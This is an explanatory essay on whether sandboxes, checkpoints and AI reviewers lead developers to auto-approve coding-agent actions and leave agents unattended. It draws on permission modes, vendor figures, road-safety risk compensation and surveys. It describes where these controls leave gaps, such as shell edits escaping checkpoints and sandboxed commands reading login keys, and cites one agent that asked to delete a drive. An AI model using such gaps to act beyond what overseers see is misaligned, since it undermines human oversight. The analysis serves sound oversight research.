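# Whether sandboxes and checkpoints lead coding-agent users to auto-approve and leave agents unattended

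## How coding agents ask for permission

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands to complete a software task for a developer. Two of the best known are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and the code editor Cursor has one built in. These agents often work on the developer's own machine, where they can reach passwords, company data and live systems, so a bad command can do damage as soon as it runs.

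According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Claude Code at launch could read files freely but had to ask for the user's approval before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Such a request, called a permission prompt, stops the agent until the user allows or refuses the action. Vendors have since added sandboxes that confine the agent's commands, checkpoints that restore earlier versions of the code, and second AI models that approve actions in the user's place. Many users now approve fewer actions one by one and leave their agents running for longer. The safeguards may have caused this change, or they may only have arrived at the same time as other causes.

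### One task through the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex handles a request such as "fix the failing tests", and other agents work in much the same way. The agent's software sends the request to a language model, along with background instructions and a list of tools. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a command to run. For a tool call, the software carries it out, adds the result to the text the model has already seen, and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user interrupts it. Bolin notes that one turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

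For this request, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent might run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the suite again to check the fix.

Developers can interrupt the agent without waiting for a permission prompt. In Claude Code, pressing Escape immediately stops the running call, and a typed correction reaches the model before its next step. Even on a small job, developers can therefore either approve steps before they happen or watch the agent work and interrupt when something looks wrong.

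### Where the agent stops

In this example, the suite also can't run until the agent downloads a missing package from a network address that nobody has approved. The table shows how Claude Code handles the job under four settings, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* and *Sandboxing*.

| Action | Manual approval | Manual approval plus sandbox, set to drop prompts | AI reviewer | Bypass mode |
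|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | Asks the user | Runs | Reviewer checks | Runs |
| Download the package | Asks the user | Asks the user | Reviewer checks | Runs |
| Search and read project files | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Edit a source file | Asks the user | Asks the user | Runs | Runs |
| Run the tests again | Asks the user | Runs | Reviewer checks | Runs |

Under manual approval, the developer answers four prompts. Standing rules can reduce the number. A developer who has told Claude Code to always allow the project's test command will see only the prompts for the download and the edit.

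A sandbox limits which files and network addresses an agent's commands can reach, and the operating system usually enforces those limits. By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands write only inside the project folder and connect only to approved addresses. Both test runs stay within those limits and go ahead. The download does not, so Claude Code asks the user about it. It also asks about the edit, because its file-editing tool works outside the sandbox, under the ordinary permission rules. The sandbox covers shell commands, the instructions a developer might type in a terminal, so no prompt appears if the agent makes the same edit with a shell command.

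According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, Codex's default settings, by contrast, also let the agent edit files inside the project folder without approval, and it would stop only for the download.

An AI reviewer is a second model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of the user. In Claude Code, this setting is called auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that edits inside the project skip the reviewer because the developer can inspect them later through version control (software, such as Git, that keeps a history of the code). Shell commands go to the reviewer unless a narrow standing rule already allows them. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer alternative. The user finds out only if the agent asks them, or after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

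The reviewer in Codex has a narrower job. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because it rules only on requests that would otherwise have gone to the user, such as the download. Neither a person nor a model reviews the test runs, which stay inside the sandbox. Cursor's reviewer works similarly. According to *Run Modes*, calls on a pre-approved list first run immediately, other shell commands then run in the sandbox where they can, and the reviewer judges the rest.

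Bypass mode turns off permission prompts. Docker's *YOLO Mode* is named after the community's nickname for this setting, and most of the popular agents have a version of it. In Claude Code, the agent then runs the whole job without stopping for approval, except in a few cases, such as when a command would delete a critical system folder or when the user has written a rule that a certain tool always needs approval.

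### Reach, consent and undo

The sandbox limits what an action can reach. The approval policy determines who must agree to the action before it runs, whether that is the user, an AI reviewer or nobody. The checkpoint, a saved state of the code or conversation, lets the user undo some of the action's effects afterwards. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* states that an AI reviewer checks individual actions and is no substitute for a boundary, because the review does not limit what a command can touch once it is allowed.

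Claude Code saves a checkpoint each time the user sends a message. If the fix turns out badly, the developer can return the code, the conversation or both to an earlier point. The coverage has large gaps, which Anthropic lists in its guide to the feature. Checkpoints track edits that the agent makes with its file-editing tools, but they miss changes made by shell commands and most edits by subagents, the helper agents to which the main one hands off work. They also cannot reverse changes to remote systems, so if the test suite wipes a shared database, rewinding the code will not restore the data. When the sandbox is set to drop prompts, the user is not asked to approve a shell command's edits and cannot undo them with a checkpoint.

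Each of the three works without the others. Claude Code's sandbox has a second setting with the same limits on files and network, in which every command still goes through the usual permission rules. A developer can also run bypass mode on an ordinary laptop with no sandbox, although Anthropic tells users never to do so. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* shows that Codex can combine "never ask" with any sandbox, including a read-only one, in which the agent can read the failing tests but not fix them. The Codex flag known as YOLO removes both the sandbox and the prompts. By contrast, Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolation, runs Cursor's agent in YOLO mode by default but keeps it inside a sandbox.

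The ability to undo changes can also by itself take the place of asking for permission. In May 2026, Cursor's *Agent Security* described an agent that by default saved most edits to project files without asking but needed approval for terminal commands. It advised users to keep their projects under version control so that they could revert the edits.

The phrase "the effect of sandboxing" is therefore ambiguous. When a Claude Code user turns on the sandbox and most prompts disappear, the approval setting that comes with the sandbox has removed them, not the boundary itself. The user could have had the boundary and kept the prompts.

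### Four meanings of less supervision

People who say that users supervise their agents less may mean that agents show fewer prompts, that more sessions run on auto-approval (any setting that lets actions run without asking the user about each one), that users pay less attention to each prompt, or that unattended runs have grown longer. An unattended run is a stretch of agent work during which nobody is watching or answering prompts. These changes often happen together, but they don't have to, as the example of the failing test shows even without the missing package.

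The number of permission prompts can fall even when a developer supervises the agent just as closely. For example, a developer on manual approval whose model needs three attempts at a fix answers seven prompts: one for the first test run, three for edits and three for repeat runs. With a better model that succeeds at the first attempt, she answers three, though she has changed no setting, reads each request as carefully as before and never leaves her desk.

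Her colleague turns on auto mode but keeps reading the commands in the terminal, ready to press Escape. His session counts as auto-approved, even though he is watching as closely as before. Auto mode usually reduces the number of prompts, but not always. If he had only asked why the tests were failing, and the agent had found the answer by reading the code, he would have seen no prompts under either setting. Some real users also seem to keep watching when they auto-approve. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users auto-approve about twice as often as new users, and also interrupt the agent more often while it works. A rise in auto-approval is therefore weak evidence that people have stopped watching.

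A user's attention can collapse without any other measure changing. A third developer, also on manual approval, gets the same three prompts at the end of a long day and allows all of them unread. A log of prompts and answers would look the same if the developer had read them carefully, because yes was the right answer to all three. Detecting the difference requires planting a prompt that should be refused. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers replaced one ordinary prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Paid testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, so the rates may not carry over to real projects, but the decline did occur among people who were all answering prompts by hand.

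How long an agent runs unattended depends partly on how long the approved command takes. If a test suite takes forty minutes instead of two, a developer might read the request carefully, approve it and go to lunch. The unattended run is then twenty times as long, even though the settings, the prompts and the developer's care in reading them haven't changed. Manual approval still limits unattended runs, because the agent has to stop at the next prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* criticizes the old default for this limit, because users could not start a large task and walk away.

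Unattended time is also the hardest of the four to measure. A vendor can easily log how long a turn lasted but has more difficulty telling whether anyone was looking at the screen. The user may have watched a forty-minute turn from start to finish.

### The causal question

Would the same users, with the same models and the same experience, supervise as much if the safeguards did not exist?

Some sandbox settings reduce the number of permission prompts largely by design, since vendors built them to do so. Sandboxes and checkpoints can affect how carefully users read, or how long they leave an agent unattended, only by changing what users believe and choose.

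Careless approval may also have helped bring about the sandbox. According to Anthropic, users were tiring of permission prompts within weeks of Claude Code's launch, and the company shipped its sandbox as a first response. In the same article, the company writes that a tight perimeter "also means you can relax oversight", which shows what the designers had in mind but doesn't measure what users did.

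The candidate explanations are these:

- The sandbox itself removes prompts, 84% of them by Anthropic's count, whatever the user thinks about risk.
- Users take less care because a safeguard has lowered the damage they expect, a pattern known as risk compensation.
- Checkpoints make it cheap to reverse a bad edit, so users review the finished work instead of each step.
- Answering many prompts wears down attention (approval fatigue) and drives some users to switch the prompts off.
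- Users learn with experience which actions need watching and which do not.
- Better models make fewer mistakes and can work for longer before they need help.
- Vendors changed the default settings, and users who never touch the settings changed with them.

Several of these can be true at once, and usage data tend not to separate them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, reporting on Anthropic's study of how people use its agents, attributes a steady rise in autonomy to growing trust among experienced users, more ambitious tasks and continued improvements to the product. The product includes the model, the sandbox, the checkpoints and the default settings, so the last factor doesn't separate their effects.

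## How a sandbox cuts the number of permission prompts

Permission prompts exist because the agent's software can't determine in advance what a command will do. For example, `npm test` runs whatever script the project has stored under that name, and that script could delete files or send data anywhere. Without a sandbox, the software has to prompt the user or rely on a list of commands that someone has judged safe. A sandbox lets it run most commands without prompting, because the operating system limits what they can reach, whatever they do.

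### From command to prompt

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. If a user turns it on and chooses the auto-allow setting, sandboxed commands run without permission prompts.

The agent next runs a build script, which Claude Code starts inside the sandbox without asking for permission. The script may call a compiler, which may call other programs, and the operating system applies the same limits to all of them. If they write only inside the project folder and need no new network address, the script finishes without a prompt.

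If the script instead tries to save a file in the user's home folder, the operating system refuses the write. The command fails and the agent reads the error. It can then ask to run the command again outside the sandbox, and the user gets a prompt.

A sandboxed command can't connect to the internet directly. Its connections go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each address against an approved list. In Claude Code, that list starts empty. When a command tries a new address, the user can refuse, allow it once or approve it permanently, according to Anthropic's documentation from around the launch. A permanent approval also applies in later sessions, so a user will probably see most of the network prompts early in a project.

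Even a user who trusts the agent no more than before will therefore see fewer prompts. Most of an agent's actions can fit inside such limits. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) count 9,280 such actions out of 10,000 in an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's own use.

The number of prompts a sandbox removes depends on how much access the vendor allows by default. Cursor's sandbox comes with a list of approved network addresses that includes the common package registries, according to Cursor's documentation. A download from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, therefore needs no prompt in Cursor but triggers one in a newly configured Claude Code sandbox. The code editor Zed blocks sandboxed commands from writing to the folder where Git keeps the project's history, so its agent has to ask for more access before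 it can commit. Broader access means fewer prompts, but it also increases the damage a bad command could do.

The sandbox can also add prompts. If a developer has a standing rule that allows the project's install script, an unsandboxed script can download from any address without a prompt. The sandbox's proxy stops the first connection to an unapproved address, and the developer has to decide whether to allow it. Users also spend some of the effort they save on prompts editing settings files. Anthropic describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring.

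### Anthropic's 84%

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (20 October 2025) announced the Claude Code sandbox and reported that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. A version on Anthropic's claude.com site is dated 8 October, but it lacks the 84% figure, has a placeholder where the link to the code should be, and contains sentences that mix old and new wording. It looks like an unfinished draft, so 20 October is the better date for both the announcement and the figure.

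Anthropic's 84% figure is a reduction in permission prompts during "internal use", which means that its own staff were answering them. InfoQ's *Anthropic Adds Sandboxing and Web Access to Claude Code* (2025) reported that the announcement covered both the sandbox for commands on the user's machine and a web version of Claude Code that runs in isolated cloud environments. When Anthropic repeated the figure in May 2026, it linked the reduction to the sandbox on the user's machine and left out the words "internal use", so a reader of the later article could easily take the 84% for a result among customers.

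The baseline was close to manual approval, but even before the sandbox, Claude Code ran a few commands without asking if it could recognize them as safe, such as `cat`, which displays a file. Anthropic hasn't said how many standing rules its staff had added on top of that. It also hasn't said how many people or sessions it measured, over what period, or whether it compared the same people before and after the sandbox or sandboxed sessions with unsandboxed ones.

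It also hasn't given the unit, such as prompts per job or prompts per day, which could change the result a lot. Suppose the sandbox cuts the prompts in a typical job from 50 to 8, and the developer uses the freed time to run three such jobs a day instead of one. Prompts per job fall by 84%, but prompts per day fall from 50 to 24, or by 52%, because the daily figure also reflects the developer's decision to run more jobs.

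Outside users could see a larger or smaller drop in prompts than Anthropic's staff. An Anthropic engineer may have started with a well-tested list of approved addresses, while a newcomer starts with an empty one and gets more prompts. But an engineer with years of standing rules would have had fewer prompts for the sandbox to remove. On native Windows, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed, so the number of prompts would not fall.

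### Cursor's 40%

Cursor's *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (18 February 2026) reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Cursor enhances agent security with sandboxing on macOS, Linux, Windows* (2026). The remaining permission requests are mainly for internet access, according to Plushcap's summary of the post.

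The two groups of agents compared in this figure may have differed in more than the sandbox. Cursor at first limited the feature to individual paid plans on macOS, according to *Agent Sandboxing*, its announcement for version 2.0 of the editor. Team and enterprise customers had to wait, and models that did not yet support the sandbox used the old system. If the numbers come from the rollout period, the unsandboxed group could have included more corporate users, more Linux and Windows machines, and different models. Corporate projects might well produce more prompts with or without a sandbox.

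The unsandboxed group could also have included people using Run Everything, Cursor's bypass mode, which has no sandbox and almost no prompts. Including them would lower the baseline and understate how much the sandbox helps someone who had been answering prompts. It is also unclear what Cursor counted as a "stop", since an agent also stops when it has finished or has a question about the task. If Cursor counted those stops and the sandbox did not affect them, permission prompts must have fallen by more than 40%.

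Even without these problems, comparing the two percentages would not show which sandbox is better, because Cursor users already had an allowlist of pre-approved commands that spared them some of the prompts a sandbox removes. If a job runs 50 shell commands and 8 of them need something outside the sandbox, a developer who used to approve every command by hand goes from 50 prompts to 8, a fall of 84%. A second developer, running the same job in the same sandbox but with an allowlist that already covers 37 of the other 42 commands, goes from 13 prompts to 8, a fall of 38%.

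Cursor built the sandbox partly because those allowlists were too generous. It had seen users allow commands such as `find`, which can delete files as well as search for them. For some users, the sandbox therefore removed prompts while also tightening control over commands that had already been running without approval. Plushcap also notes that Cursor improved the software around the model so that agents could work within the sandbox's limits, so the 40% probably reflects both the sandbox and those improvements.

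Both companies published these numbers while promoting a new feature, and neither released data that would let outsiders repeat the count. It is still hard to doubt that a sandbox reduces the number of prompts, since that follows from how the software works. The size of the reduction for each user depends mostly on how many prompts that user saw before.

### What the missing prompts might have caught

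The job with 50 commands also gives a rough estimate of how many refusals users lose when the sandbox removes prompts. Claude Code users approve about 93% of prompts. If they refuse the other 7%, they would refuse 3.5 of the 50 prompts on average. If they refused at random, the 42 removed prompts would have contained about three of those refusals (42 × 0.07 = 2.9).

But people are more likely to refuse a command that looks dangerous, and many such commands reach outside the project, for example by contacting an unknown server or changing a system file. These commands still trigger a prompt when the sandbox is on. The eight remaining prompts should therefore contain more than their share of the refusals, and the 42 removed prompts should contain fewer than three.

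The table shows how far the estimate can move while the total stays at 3.5.

| Assumption | Refusals among the 8 prompts that remain | Refusals among the 42 removed |
|---|---|---|
| Users refuse only commands that reach outside the boundary | 3.5 | 0 |
| Users refuse a quarter of the commands that reach outside | 2 | 1.5 |
| Users refuse at random | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| Users refuse only commands that stay inside | 0 | 3.5 |

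Compared with random refusal, a different pattern could raise the loss by at most about half a refusal, but could lower it by almost three refusals.

The true number is unlikely to be zero, though, because users also have reasons to refuse commands that stay inside the boundary. A command might delete a day of uncommitted work in the project folder, start a slow job the developer doesn't want, or take the wrong approach, in which case refusing it is a convenient way to redirect the agent. The sandbox allows all of these. Claude Code's default boundary also lets commands read most of the machine, including the files that hold login keys. A developer who would have refused that access no longer gets the chance, unless she has blocked those files in the settings.

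When a sandbox removes a prompt, the user loses a chance to refuse the command, and the possible harm depends on what the command does. If a script reads the login keys and tries to send them to a stranger's server, the proxy should still block the connection or prompt the user about it. But the sandbox won't stop a script from deleting uncommitted work, because the agent has permission to write in the project folder.

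One weakness of the example is that it combines an approval rate from Claude Code users in general with an 84% figure from Anthropic's staff. It would help to know the approval rate in sandboxed sessions alone. In the table's second row, users refuse two of the eight remaining prompts, or 25%, compared with 7% before. A rise like that would suggest that the sandbox mostly removes prompts users would have approved anyway. It could also mean that people read more carefully when they see fewer prompts, so the rate wouldn't settle the question. But a refusal rate that stayed at 7% would be a reason to worry about what the removed prompts had contained.

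### Where the saved attention goes

Fewer prompts also mean longer gaps between them. If the 50 prompts are spread evenly over a 100-minute job, the agent stops every two minutes. Cutting them by 40%, to 30, lengthens the gap to just over three minutes, while cutting them to eight lengthens it to twelve and a half. A developer can do little but wait during a two- or three-minute gap, but twelve minutes is long enough to answer email, start a second agent or leave the room. The sandbox therefore makes longer unattended runs possible without changing anyone's opinion of the agent, though a developer may still choose to watch it between prompts.

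She could use the saved time to supervise the agent more closely. If each prompt took ten seconds to read and answer, having 42 fewer would save seven minutes, enough to look through a fair amount of the agent's code. She could also work on another project or go for a walk. The number of prompts falls by 84% whichever she chooses.

In its marketing for sandboxes, Docker tells developers to give direction, "step away, and come back" to finished work, and describes a user who approves each action as the bottleneck. This is good evidence of what Docker wants to sell, but weak evidence of how its customers behave.

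CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026), a survey of 203 coding-agent users, reports that among respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without close review. For these users, a sandbox may remove prompts they were barely reading, and they may spend the time saved on reviewing code. But reviewing the code can't fully replace reviewing the actions, because the finished code doesn't show which files a command read outside the project or which servers it contacted. The answers are also self-reported, and the 61% figure doesn't compare people with and without a sandbox.

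Response times would be more informative. A developer who answers one of the eight remaining prompts within five seconds was probably at the screen, while one who takes forty minutes probably wasn't. Vendors could compare these delays in sandboxed and unsandboxed sessions without recording anything on the user's screen. Neither Anthropic nor Cursor published such a comparison alongside its figure. The 84% and 40% figures therefore show how much less often agents interrupted people, but not whether anyone was still watching between interruptions.

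## Whether users watch less when damage seems contained

A developer shows risk compensation if she leaves the room between prompts because she thinks a sandboxed agent can no longer do much damage. Sandboxing already reduces supervision by showing her fewer prompts, and risk compensation would reduce it further. She would also read the remaining prompts less carefully.

The idea became prominent in road safety, where researchers have argued for half a century about how large the effect is.

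### Seat belts and anti-lock brakes

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman examined safety devices, such as seat belts, that US law had begun to require in cars. Engineering studies implied that highway deaths would have been 20% higher without them. Peltzman concluded that the rules had not reduced deaths overall, because drivers had offset the extra protection by driving more dangerously. He found evidence that the devices had saved some people inside cars, but that more pedestrians had died and nonfatal accidents had become more common.

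Critics mainly attacked Peltzman's statistics. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) argues that he relied on unsuitable fatality totals and proxy measures. After adjusting the model for the involvement of cars and motorcycles, Robertson found that regulation had reduced deaths, with no sign of riskier driving in the regulated cars. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructs Peltzman's equations and finds them too unstable to support predictions.

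Later estimates were also well below full compensation. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but the engineering benefits of the devices appeared to far outweigh it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) ran Peltzman's model on richer data and found little or no riskier driving. In a Chicago Booth interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman later called the research "a primitive piece of work" and said that his critics accept the basic theory and argue only about the size of the response.

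Even good evidence that developers watch agents less closely in a sandbox would not show that the sandbox makes them less safe, because the reduced oversight could offset a tenth of the sandbox's protection or all of it.

A study of Munich taxis comes closer to an experiment. Researchers randomly assigned drivers to cabs with or without anti-lock brakes, which keep the wheels turning under hard braking and make the car more stable, especially on wet roads. They compared the drivers' accidents from 1981 to 1983. Random assignment matters because cautious drivers might otherwise choose the safer cars.

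An analysis of German crash data had suggested that fitting antilock brakes to every car could cut severe crashes by 10 to 15%. But Evans reports in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* that taxi drivers with and without the brakes had about the same overall crash rate. The Munich researchers who compared them also studied driving behavior and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. They identified six ways drivers compensated for the brakes, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating their safety in certain conditions.

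Evans points out that the two groups had different types of crashes, so their equal crash rates may not mean full compensation. The crashes that the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than the ones they prevented, so total harm apparently fell. Similarly, users who sandbox their coding agents might let more bad commands through than before and still lose less work and data overall.

A disappointing safety record can also have causes other than careless behavior. Evans compared seven General Motors models from the year before anti-lock brakes became standard with the same models a year later. On wet roads, cars with anti-lock brakes were about 32% less likely to hit the car in front but about 30% more likely to be hit from behind, with wide margins of error on both figures. A car that brakes harder gives the driver behind less time to react, even if its own driver is careful.

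Some drivers may also have lost the benefit of anti-lock brakes because they didn't know how to brake with them. *A survey of the effectiveness of ABS in reducing accidents* (Broughton and Baughan, 2000) collected answers from about 21,000 British car owners. After allowing for mileage, age and other factors, it found that cars with anti-lock brakes had about 3% fewer accidents, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. Among drivers who had the brakes, those who knew more about them reported fewer accidents.

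A developer can misunderstand a sandbox in much the same way. If she assumes that Claude Code's sandbox hides her login keys, which it doesn't do by default, she might stop checking what the agent reads. A clearer explanation of what the sandbox protects might be enough to get her to start checking again.

The comparison with driving has limits. Trusting the brakes saves a driver a few minutes, but trusting a sandbox can save a developer an afternoon, so developers may be more tempted to compensate by watching less. On the other hand, the Munich drivers did not choose their cabs, while many developers turn on a sandbox themselves, and those who do may be more careful than average.

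### When watching is worth the time

A simple model shows when a sensible user would stop watching. Let *p* be the chance that the agent takes a harmful action during a task, *L* the loss if it does, *d* the share of the harm that watching prevents, and *k* the cost of watching, which is mostly the developer's time. Watching saves *p* × *L* × *d* on average, so she watches if

*p* × *L* × *d* > *k*

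Suppose that *p* is 1%, *d* is 0.6 and *k* is $20, and that a harmful action would cost $5,000 without a sandbox. Watching saves 0.01 × $5,000 × 0.6 = $30 per task, which is more than the $20 it costs, so the user watches. Watching doesn't prevent the other 40% of the harm, so the expected harm is $20 per task.

Suppose a good sandbox cuts the most a user can lose to $500. If she leaves the agent unattended, she has a 1% chance of losing that much, so her expected loss is $5. Watching would reduce it by only $3, which isn't worth her time, so she stops. She takes less care than she did without the sandbox, but her expected loss is still much lower.

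A leakier sandbox cuts the loss only to $3,000. Watching would save $18, slightly less than it costs, so she stops watching here too. But the expected harm is now $30, more than she faced with no sandbox.

With these numbers, she stops watching when *L* falls below about $3,333 ($20 divided by 0.006), but the expected harm drops below the original $20 only when *L* is under $2,000. Any sandbox that leaves *L* between those two amounts therefore increases the expected harm. More generally, a sandbox that leads someone to stop watching reduces expected harm only if it removes a larger share of the loss than watching did, which is 60% here.

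The developer with the leaky sandbox is making a reasonable choice. Each task used to cost her $20 in expected harm and $20 in time, and now it costs her $30 in expected harm and no time. She saves $10 per task, as long as she is the one who pays for the damage.

Often the user isn't the only one harmed, and other people are then in the position of Peltzman's pedestrians. Suppose a harmful action can also cost her company's customers $4,000, for instance because faulty code reaches them, and she ignores this when deciding whether to watch. A sandbox cuts her own possible loss from $5,000 to $500 but leaves theirs unchanged, so she stops watching. Her expected harm per task falls from $20 to $5, while the customers' rises from $16 to $40.

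A better model can also lead a user to stop watching, even without a sandbox. If the possible loss stays at $5,000 but the chance of a harmful action drops from 1% to 0.1%, watching saves her only $3 on average, so she stops. The table compares this with other changes that would have the same effect.

| Change | Saving from watching | Cost of watching | Does she watch? | Expected harm per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
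| None | $30 | $20 | Yes | $20 |
| Good sandbox (*L* = $500) | $3 | $20 | No | $5 |
| Leaky sandbox (*L* = $3,000) | $18 | $20 | No | $30 |
| Much better model (*p* = 0.1%) | $3 | $20 | No | $5 |
| Slightly better model (*p* = 0.6%) | $18 | $20 | No | $30 |
| Agent works too fast to follow (*d* = 0.3) | $15 | $20 | No | $50 |
| Developer's time becomes more valuable (*k* = $40) | $30 | $40 | No | $50 |

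The good sandbox and the much better model give identical results because *p* and *L* matter only through their product. No one could tell from records of how much developers watched and how much harm followed whether *p* or *L* had changed. The slightly better model has the same problem as the leaky sandbox. Any improvement can increase harm if it is large enough to make people watch less but too small to make up for the lost attention.

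A sandbox may also change how much effort it takes to watch the agent. With permission prompts on, the agent alerts the developer when it needs a decision. Without prompts, she has to spend far more time checking the terminal to notice anything. A developer who stops watching after switching on Claude Code's auto-allow setting may therefore have made no judgment about danger. Claude Code's other sandbox setting would be a better test of risk compensation because it keeps the usual prompts and changes only the boundary.

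Finally, the user decides whether to watch based on how large she believes the loss would be. If she thinks the sandbox has cut it to $500 when it is still $5,000, she stops watching and the expected harm rises to $50, two and a half times what it was before she installed the sandbox.

### What developers say about isolated environments

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners about granting permissions to agents. Of the 107 respondents who completed the questions on permissions, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment. The researchers based the survey, which 115 people completed, on interviews they conducted with 18 practitioners between June and August 2026.

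Users can grant permission more readily without paying less attention. A developer can read a deletion command carefully and allow it because it would affect only a disposable copy of the project. On her own laptop, she might refuse the same command after reading it just as carefully. The 82.2% figure would include her, even though her supervision hasn't weakened.

The figure also depends on the wording. Only 55.1% said they were more likely to grant permission when safeguards constrained risky actions, even though an isolated environment is one such safeguard. Respondents may have been thinking of other safeguards, such as a filter that blocks certain commands. Still, the 27-point gap is a reason not to treat either percentage as a precise measure of how much people trust sandboxes.

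Three interviewees gave more direct evidence of reduced attention. They told Salerno and colleagues that in a controlled environment they pay less attention to permission requests, relying on the sandbox and giving the agent more freedom inside it. These descriptions of their own work match what the theory of risk compensation would predict.

But all three also gave other reasons for trusting agents or checking them less. One had become more trusting as the tools matured. Another mentioned the vendor's reputation. The third said that there were too many requests to go through, that the agent had worked reliably several times, and that the requests had become so familiar that "I stopped caring". Without the sandbox, this developer might start reading prompts again, or might carry on as before for the other reasons.

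In the survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 31.8% said they paid less attention after an agent had worked reliably. Both changes can happen without a sandbox. Salerno and colleagues think the 33.6% is probably an underestimate because respondents were reporting their own carelessness.

These shares and the 82.2% don't show that isolation matters more than experience, because the questions were too different. The 82.2% comes from a question about what would make a person more likely to say yes, which is easy to admit and can be good judgment. The other questions required people to admit that they had become less careful. A fair comparison would require asking the same people how much less closely they read a prompt in each situation or, better, measuring it.

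Some people want containment so that they can watch less. One respondent asked for agents that could use only selected folders and tools, so that they would no longer need constant attention. Reduced supervision would be this person's purpose in using a sandbox, so it would be wrong to call it careless.

Other users stay alert even when the agent is confined. One interviewee described an agent in a confined environment that asked to delete the C drive, the main disk on a Windows computer. This developer is suspicious of deletion requests, asks why the deletion is needed, and prefers to do it personally if there is a good reason. The developer is even more cautious outside a controlled environment.

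The survey also covered how people oversee agents in general. Of the 107 respondents, 54 (50.5%) set limits before the agent starts, for example through its configuration, and 43 (40.2%) sometimes let it run with little active monitoring. Whether the same people do both matters for risk compensation, but Salerno and colleagues reported only the total for each answer, so the overlap could be anything from nobody to all 43.

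Respondents were recruited through professional contacts, social media and online communities such as Reddit, so people with strong views on permissions may be overrepresented. The survey had no question about which tools people used, so its data can't be used to compare users of agents with and without a built-in sandbox.

### Whether people with more safeguards delegate more

For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 and compared each person's answers to different questions. Half of the developers used coding agents every day. Each developer rated how much autonomy they gave their agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning, from close supervision to independent work. They also reported which safeguards they used and how often they approved seven types of action without close review. CodeReport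 Global's 61% figure matches a result from this survey, so the two are not independent evidence.

Wu and colleagues wanted to know whether people who gave agents more autonomy made up for it with extra safeguards or closer review. The same comparison is a rough test of risk compensation. If safeguards make people comfortable leaving an agent alone, people who use them should report giving agents more autonomy.

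None of the 110 combinations of 11 activities and ten safeguards showed a statistically significant association between autonomy and safeguard use. But higher autonomy was associated with more frequent approval without close review in 48 of the 77 combinations of activity and action type. These correlations were weak to moderate, ranging from 0.16 to 0.43 on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one.

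One reading is that some developers are more relaxed than others. They give the agent more freedom, look less closely at what it asks for, and are no more likely to have protected themselves first. This fits another result, that differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. If people mostly adjusted their supervision to the possible damage, the activity should explain more of the variation.

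Other results from the survey fit poorly with the idea that people decide how closely to watch agents by weighing the risk. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone or cause other serious harm, also reported more approval without close review for six of the seven action types.

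Risk compensation is a claim about how one person's behavior changes when the danger changes, so differences between people are only indirect evidence about it and can mislead. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70.1% said they paid closer attention when the work was important or risky. That can be true even if some people who do riskier work check less than others. A developer of medical software might check agents more carefully on a risky task than on an easy one, and still check less on both than a nervous hobbyist does.

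The lack of any association with safeguards may not apply to sandboxes, because Wu and colleagues did not report sandbox use separately. The closest safeguard to sandboxing that they describe is restricting what the agent can access, which 53% of developers did. The most common safeguard, at 63%, was requiring approval or a warning before risky actions. Developers who require approval are almost by definition supervising the agent more closely, so this safeguard might well be associated with less autonomy even if sandboxes were associated with more.

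At the usual 5% threshold, 110 tests would produce five or six false alarms on average, so Wu and colleagues applied a correction that required stronger evidence. This limited how small an effect the survey could detect. As a rough estimate, if half of the 203 developers used a certain safeguard and autonomy were counted as simply high or low, a difference in only one activity would have to be about 25 percentage points to pass, for example 65% of users giving high autonomy against 40% of non-users. If the safeguard made a difference in all 11 activities, about 20 points in each would be enough. The actual test used the full five-point scale, which makes it somewhat more sensitive.

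The survey could therefore easily have missed a 15-point association between sandboxes and autonomy. If most of the ten safeguards had been associated with 15 points more autonomy in most activities, many of those results would probably have remained significant after the correction. The survey is decent evidence against a strong, general link between safeguards and autonomy, but weak evidence about any one safeguard.

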